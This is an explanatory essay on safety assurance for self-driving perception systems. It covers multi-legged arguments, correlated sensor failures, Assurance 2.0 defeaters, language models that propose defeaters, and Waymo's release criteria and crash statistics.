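Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed one such argument in detail. The claim is again that a program fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, the program runs thousands of test cases, and a judge, called an oracle, decides whether each output is right. In the verification leg, engineers try to prove that the program meets its written specification.

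The testing leg depends on a correct oracle, and the verification leg depends on a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright make the pessimistic assumptions that a faulty oracle overlooks every failure and that any program passes verification against a faulty specification. The two faults may well occur together, since people who misunderstand what the program should do can get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

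The model is a Bayesian network in which twelve numbers represent an expert's beliefs, such as how likely the program is to be perfect. Littlewood and Wright solved it with formulas instead of software to see which beliefs most affect the result.

In one example, which they describe as reasonably plausible, verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and so do 4,602 tests without a failure. Together they leave 4.5%, a little over a third. Littlewood and Wright say that the expert's doubts about the specification and the oracle are positively linked in this example, but the beliefs they list have a negative link. The chance that both are wrong is 10%, while independence would give 17.5%. Their formula gives the following results for other links between the same doubts:

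| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt left by both legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (the published beliefs) | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (independence) | 6.9% |
| 25% (a positive link of the same size) | 9.1% |

With a positive link, more than half of the benefit disappears. In another example, where the link is positive and the specification and oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, adding verification to the tests only lowers the doubt from 7.4% to 6.2%. The reduction to a third is therefore possible, but it depends on the two legs tending not to fail together, which a developer would have to justify.

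### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found beliefs under which a second leg does harm, even though it supports the claim when used alone:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Adding the verification to the tests raises the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. We can see why by imagining 100,000 programs that have all passed the tests, in the proportions the expert's beliefs imply.

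1. For about 42 of them, the specification and the oracle are both wrong. The tests say nothing about these programs, and 37 of them violate the claim. Nearly all the others satisfy it, so the doubt is 37 in 100,000.
2. All 100,000 programs now go through verification. The expert believes that only about one in 100 is perfect. Against a correct specification, a program with any fault almost never passes, even if it would fail only once in a billion demands. About 1,085 programs with a correct specification pass.
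3. The 42 programs with a wrong specification all pass, because a wrong specification stops nothing.
4. Of the roughly 1,127 programs left, 37 violate the claim, which is 3.3%.

Verification has removed almost none of the remaining bad programs and about 99% of the good ones. It would have been useful without the tests, because it would also have removed the many ordinary bad programs that the tests had already caught. Littlewood and Wright stress that successful tests cast doubt on the oracle and, through it, on the specification. In their figures this effect is small, since the tests raise the chance of a wrong specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%. The successful verification then raises it to 3.7%.

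Evidence lowers confidence in a claim when the evidence is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Here a successful verification is unlikely even if the claim is true, because most programs that fail less than once in 1,000 demands still contain a fault. The problem arises because verification concerns whether the program is perfect, while the claim is only that it rarely fails. Littlewood and Wright prove that if the claim were that the program never fails, a clean test record could not lower confidence in it. Rushby notes in teaching slides that the paradoxes disappear when one line of evidence is an idealised verification, which establishes perfection.

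Test results that are better than expected can also weaken a single line of evidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the expert expects a program to fail about seven times in 17,921 tests, which would comfortably satisfy the claim. When the tests show no failures, the probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%, and confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 67%. A team whose detector usually misses one pedestrian in 100 should likewise be suspicious of a test with 2,000 pedestrians and no misses, and check the labels before trusting the result.

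Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search, and some of the expert beliefs in them are odd. In the two-legged case, the expert is 99.97% sure that the specification is correct but almost equally sure that the program has a fault. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. The size of the effect is probably an artefact of the search, but the mechanism requires only a check that good systems rarely pass and that every system passes when a shared error is present.

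### Two detector tests with one labelling policy

For a pedestrian detector, the labels are the oracle, the standard for judging whether its output is correct. Suppose a developer runs an accuracy test on labelled images, then adds artificial rain and blur to the same images for a robustness test. Both tests use the same labels, so if the labelling policy excludes a man behind a mattress, neither test records a miss when the detector fails to detect him.

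Assume that each test would leave a 5% doubt about the claim if the labels were sound, and that there is a 4% chance that the policy hides a dangerous group of people. As in Bloomfield and Littlewood's treatment, the claim counts as false in that case. One test then leaves a doubt of

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.088

If the two tests had separate labelling policies with independent errors, and all other doubts were independent too, the developer could multiply:

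0.088 × 0.088 = 0.008

With a shared policy, only the other doubts multiply:

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.042

| Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|
| One test | 8.8% |
| Two tests, independent policies | 0.8% |
| Two tests, shared policy | 4.2% |
| Three tests, shared policy | 4.0% |
| Two tests, shared policy, after an audit that halves the chance of a policy error | 2.2% |

A developer who overlooks the shared policy would understate the doubt by a factor of five. The second test is still worth running because it halves the doubt. After that, auditing the policy nearly halves the doubt again, while a third test barely reduces it. Even the 4.2% figure is optimistic, because two tests on the same images also share any bias in how the developer chose those images.

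The problem doesn't show up in the test results, because both tests miss the same people and their results therefore agree. A better second line of evidence would have a different weakness. On a test track, for instance, engineers know where they put the dummy and don't need an annotator to find it. The track results depend instead on how closely dummies resemble people, which labelling errors don't affect.

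### Multiplying the failures of camera, radar and lidar

Car makers and their suppliers use the same reasoning for sensors. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds one perception subsystem with only cameras and another with radar and lidar. According to the company, this makes the subsystems more independent, so engineers can multiply their miss probabilities to find the chance that both overlook a critical object. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* quotes its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, comparing the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once.

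Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, quantifies the claim. If two subsystems each have a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could check the 10,000-hour figure for one subsystem in a few months. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validating the subsystems separately reduces the data needed from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

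The multiplication is cautious in one respect. It counts two failures in the same hour as a joint failure, although a camera error lasting one second and a lidar error half an hour later need not endanger anyone. The difficulty is independence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the probability that two subsystems fail together, when each fails with a small probability p, as approximately

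ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. For Weast's two subsystems, p is 1/10,000 per hour:

| Correlation ρ | Both subsystems fail together once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.001 | 9 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 million hours |
| 0.16 | 62,000 hours |

Weast's goal is 10 million hours, so a correlation of 0.001 is already slightly too high.

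*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's more formal work, assumes only approximate independence, which allows joint failures to be up to c times as frequent as the product of the separate failure rates. This assumption is easier to defend, but it still requires a value for c. If the failures have a correlation of 0.01 and each occurs at Weast's rate, c is about 100.

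Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between small networks that classify simple images. For handwritten letters, the correlation between two networks' errors was 0.71 if they learned from the same data and 0.58 if they learned from separate data. Using different network designs hardly changed the correlation. Training the networks to make different errors lowered it, but strong versions of this training also made the networks less accurate. To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed five networks a three-dimensional digit, each from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. They caution that these results don't transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically.

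For real sensors, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their counts allow a comparison with independence:

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
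| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| All objects within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |

Within 10 metres, the two detectors miss the same object almost twice as often as the product of their individual miss rates predicts, and the correlation between their misses is 0.16. For pedestrians the correlation is 0.31, partly because distant or hidden people are hard for both sensors to detect.

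These figures don't refute Mobileye. They cover every labelled object in single frames, including many that no car would need to brake for, while Weast counts only failures that could lead to a crash. The detectors are also research models without radar. But the product of the two failure rates is wrong here even at close range, and the factor of two for common misses may not hold for rare ones. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay at 0.16 if the failure rate fell to one in 10,000, but if it did, joint failures would be about 1,600 times as frequent as the product.

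Some shared causes of failure lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence reasonable when low sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps working, but not when calibration errors or software faults corrupt or delay the data before fusion. Labels are another shared cause. Mobileye argues that perception errors are easy to count because any two people would agree on whether there is a car ahead. That is plausible for a car but less so for a man behind a mattress. If the labels omit him and both subsystems are tested against them, neither test will count a failure to detect him.

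Developers can't avoid the long test by first proving that the correlation between the subsystems' failures is low. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this proof needs about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because the dependence shows up only when both subsystems fail, which is rare. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend diversity as a sound principle but advise against assuming that failures are independent. They want developers to use experimental data on the correlation where possible.

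Even at a correlation of 0.16, Weast's two subsystems would fail together about one-sixth as often as one fails alone. Mobileye points out that if one subsystem fails, the other can keep driving the car, which is useful even when the failures are not fully independent. Both are good reasons to build the second subsystem, but a sixfold improvement is far smaller than the 10,000-fold improvement calculated by multiplying their failure rates.

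## Assurance 2.0 and the search for reasons an argument may fail

An error that two tests share is much less dangerous once somebody has noticed it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed that developers look for such errors before they calculate anything. They consider a case convincing when its logic is sound and no credible doubt remains unanswered.

### Five kinds of step

Assurance 2.0 uses claims-argument-evidence diagrams, a relative of Goal Structuring Notation in which claims take the place of goals. Engineers may connect these claims only by five kinds of step, called blocks:

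| Block | Use | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Detects pedestrians reliably" becomes "misses at most 7% within 50 metres" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something equivalent | Recorded images stand in for the live camera |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Day, dusk and night |
| Calculation | Derives one value from others | Overall miss rate from the rates for day, dusk and night |
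| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to an observation | The test report |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, require every step to be deductive, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. This usually requires a side claim (or side condition) stating what makes the step valid. If developers split a claim into day, dusk and night, the side claim is that the car meets no other lighting, which a tunnel at noon would refute. The premise Cheng and colleagues had to add to their proof, that the label covers the whole pedestrian, serves the same purpose.

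In Assurance 2.0, evidence first supports a claim about something measured, which then supports a claim about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with American warplanes of the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, but these figures covered only planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, and advised putting armour where the returning planes had fewer holes. For a detector, "finds 98% of labelled pedestrians" is the measured claim and "finds 98% of pedestrians" is the useful one. The inference from the first to the second fails if the annotators overlooked people.

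### How a doubt changes the case

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo*, a 2024 study of language models, distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a recording of the detector missing a child. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as poor labels. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound, such as the test streets all being in another country.

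In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to the diagram. The claim it challenges then counts as unsupported, even before anyone investigates. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the claim regains its earlier status, and the defeater stays on file for assessors who have the same doubt. If the investigation confirms it, the developers have to change the argument or the system. A confirmed defeater usually leaves the claim unsupported rather than false, because a flaw in the evidence for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. The exception is an "exact" defeater, which states the negation of the claim, so confirming it shows that the claim is false.

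Developers may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but they must then show that the risk of being wrong about it, given the worst consequences, is below a threshold. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby also want to limit their number. For example, developers might be able to accept ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool but not 100.

The case is finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that the developers have dealt with every credible doubt and are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes this standard from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. The developers can meet it without being certain, as long as they know what doubts remain.

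That standard is very hard for a detector in city traffic to meet. Before the motoring club ADAC ran its tests, a team might have believed it had no unexamined doubts without ever having thought of reflective clothing. In practice, the standard depends on what counts as "credible", which the assessor has to decide.

### Where numbers are allowed

Bloomfield and Rushby don't reject probability. If the requirement itself is a number, such as a failure rate below one in a million, they want it stated inside the claim and supported by statistical evidence. They also use probability to weigh evidence. One of their measures comes from the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

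weight = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The weight of a piece of evidence is the base-10 logarithm of its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a detector would pass a second test on the same labels with a probability of 95% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. The weight is then only 0.02. If the test were instead run on a track with dummies, and the probability of passing were still 95% if the claim is true but 20% if it is false, the weight would be 0.68. These numbers are invented. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend an informal version, in which developers consider whether they would have seen the same result if the claim were false.

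A further use is to express confidence in the whole case, but only after settling the logic and the defeaters. This helps in deciding what evidence to leave out when a less critical system needs less of it. Bloomfield and Rushby's original method multiplied the confidence in all items at the bottom of the argument. With 110 items at 99% each, confidence in the top claim would be 33%, and deleting half the items would raise it to 58%. They had noticed this oddity and pointed out that the deletion would fail the logical check. By December 2025, they no longer recommended the method for general use, and they now choose the formula according to why a claim has several parts.

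Developers can also use probability to combine their understanding of a system with its test results. Without other information, a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure has roughly an even chance of running another *n* without one. If developers are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, the same record supports expecting about 10*n* more failure-free hours. For aircraft software, that prior confidence comes from knowing in detail how the program works.

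A neural network offers no such starting point. Assurance requires near-complete understanding, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider infeasible for machine learning. A detector with a measured miss rate also can't count as free of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to surround the network with guards, which are simpler components that check its behaviour, and with diverse backups. But a guard for a car often has to perceive the same pedestrians, so it needs machine learning too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, had already judged methods for verifying such components too immature to support claims about their behaviour.

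### One perception claim with three defeaters

SMIRK's published results are well suited to trying the procedure on a real perception claim, although its developers used AMLAS and did not draw up the defeaters below. The claim is that SMIRK, with its monitor, misses pedestrians within 50 metres in at most 7% of images, whatever the pedestrians look like. The measured claim is that it missed 3.2% in the verification data. Inferring the first claim from the second requires the side claim that this average doesn't hide a group of people whom SMIRK recognises badly.

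| Defeater | What the data show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The count may leave out badly placed boxes | There are 21 such boxes in about 87,000 images, so the rate would rise by 0.02 points at most | Refuted |
| The monitor rejects the construction worker | His estimated miss rate is almost 9% | Confirmed |
| Three figures can't represent all pedestrians in the domain | The domain has eight, and the developers used the other five for training and internal tests | Open |

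The claim is therefore unsupported, although the verification team accepted it on the same data.

The confirmed defeater is too serious to accept as a residual doubt, since a construction worker the system fails to detect may die. The developers could change the training data or the monitor's response, or they could exclude construction workers from the operational design domain. The exclusion would repair the argument, but it would protect workers only if the car could recognise that it had left its domain.

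To resolve the open defeater, the developers could retrain the network several times, leaving out different figures each time. But the results would describe several slightly different networks, only one of which would be in the car.

### The 2025 framework for self-driving vehicles

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, try to make an Assurance 2.0 case complete by giving it a fixed structure. They work at the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company whose AV2.0 system uses a single end-to-end network to drive.

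Chen and colleagues split the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, into three phases: requirements, testing, and the time after release. They divide these phases into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage they consider five factors borrowed from quality control in factories: people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment. Each factor needs one argument that it is appropriate and another that someone has measured its quality. That gives at least 150 parts (15 × 5 × 2), which engineers enter in spreadsheets.

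The published case study fills in three parts of this structure for AV2.0: the requirements documents, the test staff and the methods for monitoring the vehicle after release. For example, the claim that suitable people plan the tests rests on the résumés of the test manager, the project manager and the head of quality assurance, and on a report confirming that each has the necessary qualifications and experience.

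None of the three portions contains a claim that the vehicle perceives pedestrians or anything else. The closest is a claim about the materials for analysing requirements:

1. The claim is that these materials are appropriate.
2. The evidence includes a prioritised list of requirements.
3. A measurement claim states that the list meets the criteria of several standards and of OASISS, a scoring scheme for the data used to train and test the network.
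4. The evidence for the measurement claim is a validation report and an OASISS scoring report.

Chen and colleagues give no score or passing mark. They also attach no defeater to this or any other claim in the case study, although defeaters are the main innovation of the approach they use. An obvious defeater would be that a dataset can cover all roads and weather in the domain without showing anyone in work clothes.

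The study therefore shows that engineers can fill in parts of the template for a real product. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the template makes cases more complete, quicker to write and easier to understand, but they didn't measure the time it took, compare it with another method or ask readers what they understood. They leave the software for turning the spreadsheets into diagrams for future work. They also concede that their qualitative measurements aren't enough for complex evidence, which surely includes evidence about perception.

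### A separate argument for trusting the evidence

Assurance 2.0 puts doubts about the evidence in the same diagram as claims about the vehicle. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) keep them apart in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*. They use a safety argument to explain why the detector meets its requirements, and they require a separate confidence argument to justify believing the safety argument at six marked points. Two of these points concern the vehicle: whether the assumptions about the domain are valid and whether the detector's targets are strict enough for the whole system. The others concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the test results.

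The separation keeps the safety argument short and prevents the common confusion between weak evidence of safety and evidence that a detector is unsafe. More tests would help when a safe detector has weak evidence behind it, but not when excellent evidence already shows that the detector is unsafe.

Burton and colleagues use four questions to examine the evidence from a test set, and apply the same questions to a method that searches for small image changes that alter the output:

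| Question | Ordinary test set | Search around selected images |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal the relevant faults? | It measures overall performance but may miss a systematic weakness | It finds only sensitivity to the chosen kind of change |
| Does the measurement matter for safety? | Yes, if the images resemble those in the car | The connection with failures on the road is unclear |
| Are the samples representative? | They may share the training data's bias and lack rare cases | The result depends on which images the developers start from |
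| Does the result apply to the whole domain? | Only as far as the size and distribution of the data allow | Only with further assumptions |

The two methods have partly different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. Neither is sufficient to answer the last question, so passing both still leaves the most important step unresolved.

### Feature maps as counter-evidence

Burton and colleagues then looked for evidence against their own confidence argument. The detector had to find partly hidden people, for instance those behind a pushchair. The usual evidence would be a good score on a test set that includes such people. They asked whether this score could reveal a network that relies too heavily on one part of the body.

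Burton and colleagues trained a small network, SqueezeNet, on street scenes from the CityPersons dataset and examined its feature maps, which are grids of intermediate values that show where in an image the network responds to a learned pattern. They selected ten maps that responded to people's lower bodies. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower part of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole image. Then they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich and compared the results.

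The ten maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the legs were visible, but in only 5% to 25% when the legs were covered. Burton and colleagues concluded that an overall score can hide an undue focus on the lower body, and that they had to reassess how well the test set reveals problems with hidden people.

This is an undercutting defeater for the confidence argument, but it doesn't show that the detector is unsafe. They chose the maps because those maps respond to legs, so unsurprisingly the maps stopped responding when the legs were covered. Other maps may respond to heads and shoulders. In the one example they print, the network still detects a woman whose lower half is covered. The most important number would be how many of the covered pedestrians the network missed, but they don't report it.

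The analysis is still useful because developers can use it to decide what to test next. A network that relies on legs might find the man with the mattress, who is visible from the knees down, but miss someone standing behind a parked car. Both kinds of network could get the same score on a test set that groups all partly hidden people together. Reporting the miss rate separately for each hidden part of the body would fix this.

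### Why three out of five is not 60%

If a case consists of doubts and answers, one could measure confidence in it by counting them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false, which philosophers call eliminative induction. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein turned it into a method for assurance cases, in which users start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it.

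If developers have identified five defeaters and eliminated three, they record the two counts as 3/5. This does not mean the claim has a 60% chance of being true, because the counts don't measure how likely or serious each defeater is. The two that remain may both be trivial, or one may be serious, like the one about the construction worker.

The record also behaves differently from a probability. If a reviewer discovers a sixth defeater, the record changes from 3/5 to 3/6, although the detector is the same and the team understands it better. If the developers then eliminate the new defeater, the record becomes 4/6. A record of 30/50 has the same ratio as 3/5 but usually reflects a much more thorough search.

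Developers can also inflate the count. Adding 20 objections that nobody takes seriously, and refuting them all, raises it from 3/5 to 23/25 but leaves the two that matter unanswered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each defeater, what assumptions that judgement depends on and how much the defeater could damage the argument. Reviewers can then judge whether the refuted objections mattered.

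### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence as supporting it too. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, whereas people trying to show that it is unsafe would collect different evidence and interpret the same results differently. She concludes that engineers should search for ways the system can cause harm, as a hazard analysis does. Drawing on a white paper she wrote in 2020, Chen and colleagues add that Goal Structuring Notation mainly shows how an argument is arranged, not whether its content is valid, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram only afterwards, the habit that Loba and colleagues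 criticise.

SMIRK's safety case fits this description well. Its developers published figures that contradict their own conclusion. There may be other explanations, such as lack of time, but the way they built the argument did not require them to look for reasons it might fail.

Bloomfield and Rushby take the criticism seriously. They write that external reviewers are a good defence but usually review only occasionally, mostly near the end. Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter the bias at every step by requiring developers to raise defeaters against their own claims and consider how likely the evidence would be if those claims were false. Developers can also write a countercase, a complete argument that the system is unsafe.

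These replies meet Leveson's objection in principle, since a countercase is very close to what she asks for. They are weaker in practice when the same team writes the case, chooses the defeaters and decides which ones to dismiss. A developer convinced that the detector is safe will easily think of doubts that the existing tests already resolve. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the best way to raise and manage defeaters still needs evaluation. A fair test would give two halves of a group of assessors the same case with planted errors, require only one half to write defeaters, and count how many errors each half finds.

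### What practitioners do and what language models find

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. They most often used peer review, reasoning with defeaters and checklists to judge confidence, and they preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones. Diemert and Weber cite the extra work as a main barrier to using numerical methods. Interviews with 19 people can show which methods practitioners use, but not how common those methods are in the car industry or whether they lead to safer systems.

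People can produce many defeaters when given time. The six published cases from which Diemert and Weber took their typical dimensions contain 593 defeaters, from 45 in the smallest set to 153 in the largest. The case for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, has 105, plus 9 doubts marked as residual. These totals are evidence of effort, but readers can't tell from them how many defeaters led to a change in the system or how many important ones the authors overlooked.

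Language models could reduce the effort of finding defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested this on two case studies, one of which included claims about a drone's battery. The models found defeaters that experts had already identified and suggested plausible new ones. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) examined whether OpenAI's model understood the notation of eliminative argumentation, and found that the model could use the notation to write several types of defeater. Both were early trials, and today's models are far more capable, so the results probably underestimate what a model can now do.

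Neither trial shows that the suggestions make a detector safer. A model can easily produce a plausible objection, but an engineer may need days to investigate it, and a long list of weak objections would inflate the count that *Defeater Cards* warns about. Researchers could run a harder test with SMIRK by giving a model the published safety case, without any later criticism, and checking whether its objections include the construction worker.

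## Waymo and the use of road experience

Road experience can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to raise as defeaters. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It has also published its method for deciding when new software is ready, so outsiders can compare its recalls with the kinds of evidence that should have revealed the problems.

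### How Waymo approves a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet, such as a stranger getting into a car. Each layer needs its own acceptance criteria, and the safety case has to justify both the criteria and the quality of the evidence. The paper explains this method but does not include the safety case itself.

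Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each release. Waymo (2025) presents them as a model for an industry that has no agreed way to make this decision. The evidence comes together in roughly this order:

1. Engineers list the causes of each hazard, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and turn the results into requirements with tests attached.
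2. They test how the car responds when another road user creates a conflict. The benchmark is a model of a sober driver who is always watching the conflict. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) names simulation, closed courses and public roads as the company's three types of testing.
3. They predict the new version's crash rate. For this they combine real collisions and near misses from earlier driving with simulations of how such events could have turned out, and compare the result with a human benchmark.
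4. The company releases the software to part of the fleet first. It limits the total mileage and decides how much of it each city gets.
5. A field safety team compares the car's performance with the prediction and can restrict or suspend the service. Waymo already described this last step in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

None of the twelve criteria is about perception as such, and the guidelines contain no recall target. A weak detector could still show up under at least seven of them:

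| Criterion | How a perception weakness could show up |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers trace a hazard to an insufficiency in a component |
| Verification and validation | A perception requirement fails its test |
| Collision avoidance testing | The car reacts later than the model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | The predicted crash rate rises |
| Vulnerable road users | Worrying events cluster around, say, scooter riders |
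| High severity assessment | Engineers keep discovering new scenarios that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | Engineers trace a bug to perception and rate it by its worst plausible outcome |

The other five are cybersecurity, impeded progress (needless stops and stranded cars), compliance with traffic rules, risk management and field safety. Only the first two criteria in the table require evidence about individual components. Under most of the others, failing to detect a pedestrian counts only if the failure changes what the car does.

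The criteria can conflict, and Waymo has no formula for resolving those conflicts. Favarò and colleagues consider a fully numerical total of all risks not yet possible. Instead, the owner of each method writes a report on the release, a steering committee of senior managers drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also approve a release with limits. For example, it can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain if a version looks good overall but the evidence for dense fog is limited.

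Under Burton's condition, the argument fails if any single item fails. At Waymo, no criterion formally outranks the others, and one failed indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments. This flexibility is reasonable when the items have no common unit, but outsiders can't tell which items outweighed others because the company publishes neither its current targets nor the reports.

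Two safeguards address weaknesses of earlier approaches. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to choose a target the software has already met. A team separate from the owners of the methods writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias, though all of these people work for Waymo.

### The crash record

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reductions and the differences in crash numbers, and the counts below are calculated from these. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts, assuming no error in the human benchmark.

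| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on streets, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

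The reduction is therefore large even under a less favourable assumption, but Waymo's publicity overstates how precisely it is known. In a September 2026 post, the company wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, reasoning that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. But the figure of 841 avoided crashes is an estimate, and it falls to about 510 without the allowance for unreported crashes.

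The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier Waymo study covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each with injured cyclists and motorcyclists.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports on automated vehicles with state records of human drivers' crashes. For crashes that a person would typically report to the police, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (Carrier Management,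 2026), which gives an interval of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction.

The two comparisons differ most in Austin, where IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, though on a small sample, while Waymo's page shows 84% fewer injury crashes. They also rank two larger markets, San Francisco and Phoenix, in opposite order. IIHS found a reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, while Waymo's page shows reductions in injury crashes of 90% and 71%. The outcomes are not the same, since most police-reportable crashes injure nobody, but the human benchmark also affects the results. Waymo's own injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), while its benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a city's percentage can depend more on the benchmark than on Waymo's own injury rate.

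### Which component, and which version?

A crash record measures the whole vehicle, so two cars with very different detectors can have the same record. Suppose that one car's camera detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and that its other sensors and planner act as a backup that makes up for all but one in 1,000 of these misses. A second car's detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and its backup fails one time in ten. Both cars fail in one encounter out of 100,000. If a new release disabled the backup in each car, the first would fail 1,000 times as often as before and the second ten times as often.

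The record also belongs to many versions of the software. For fatal crashes, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles a developer would need. Americans died on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, without a single death, the required distance n follows from the formula for clean trials:

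n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the fatality rate of human drivers.

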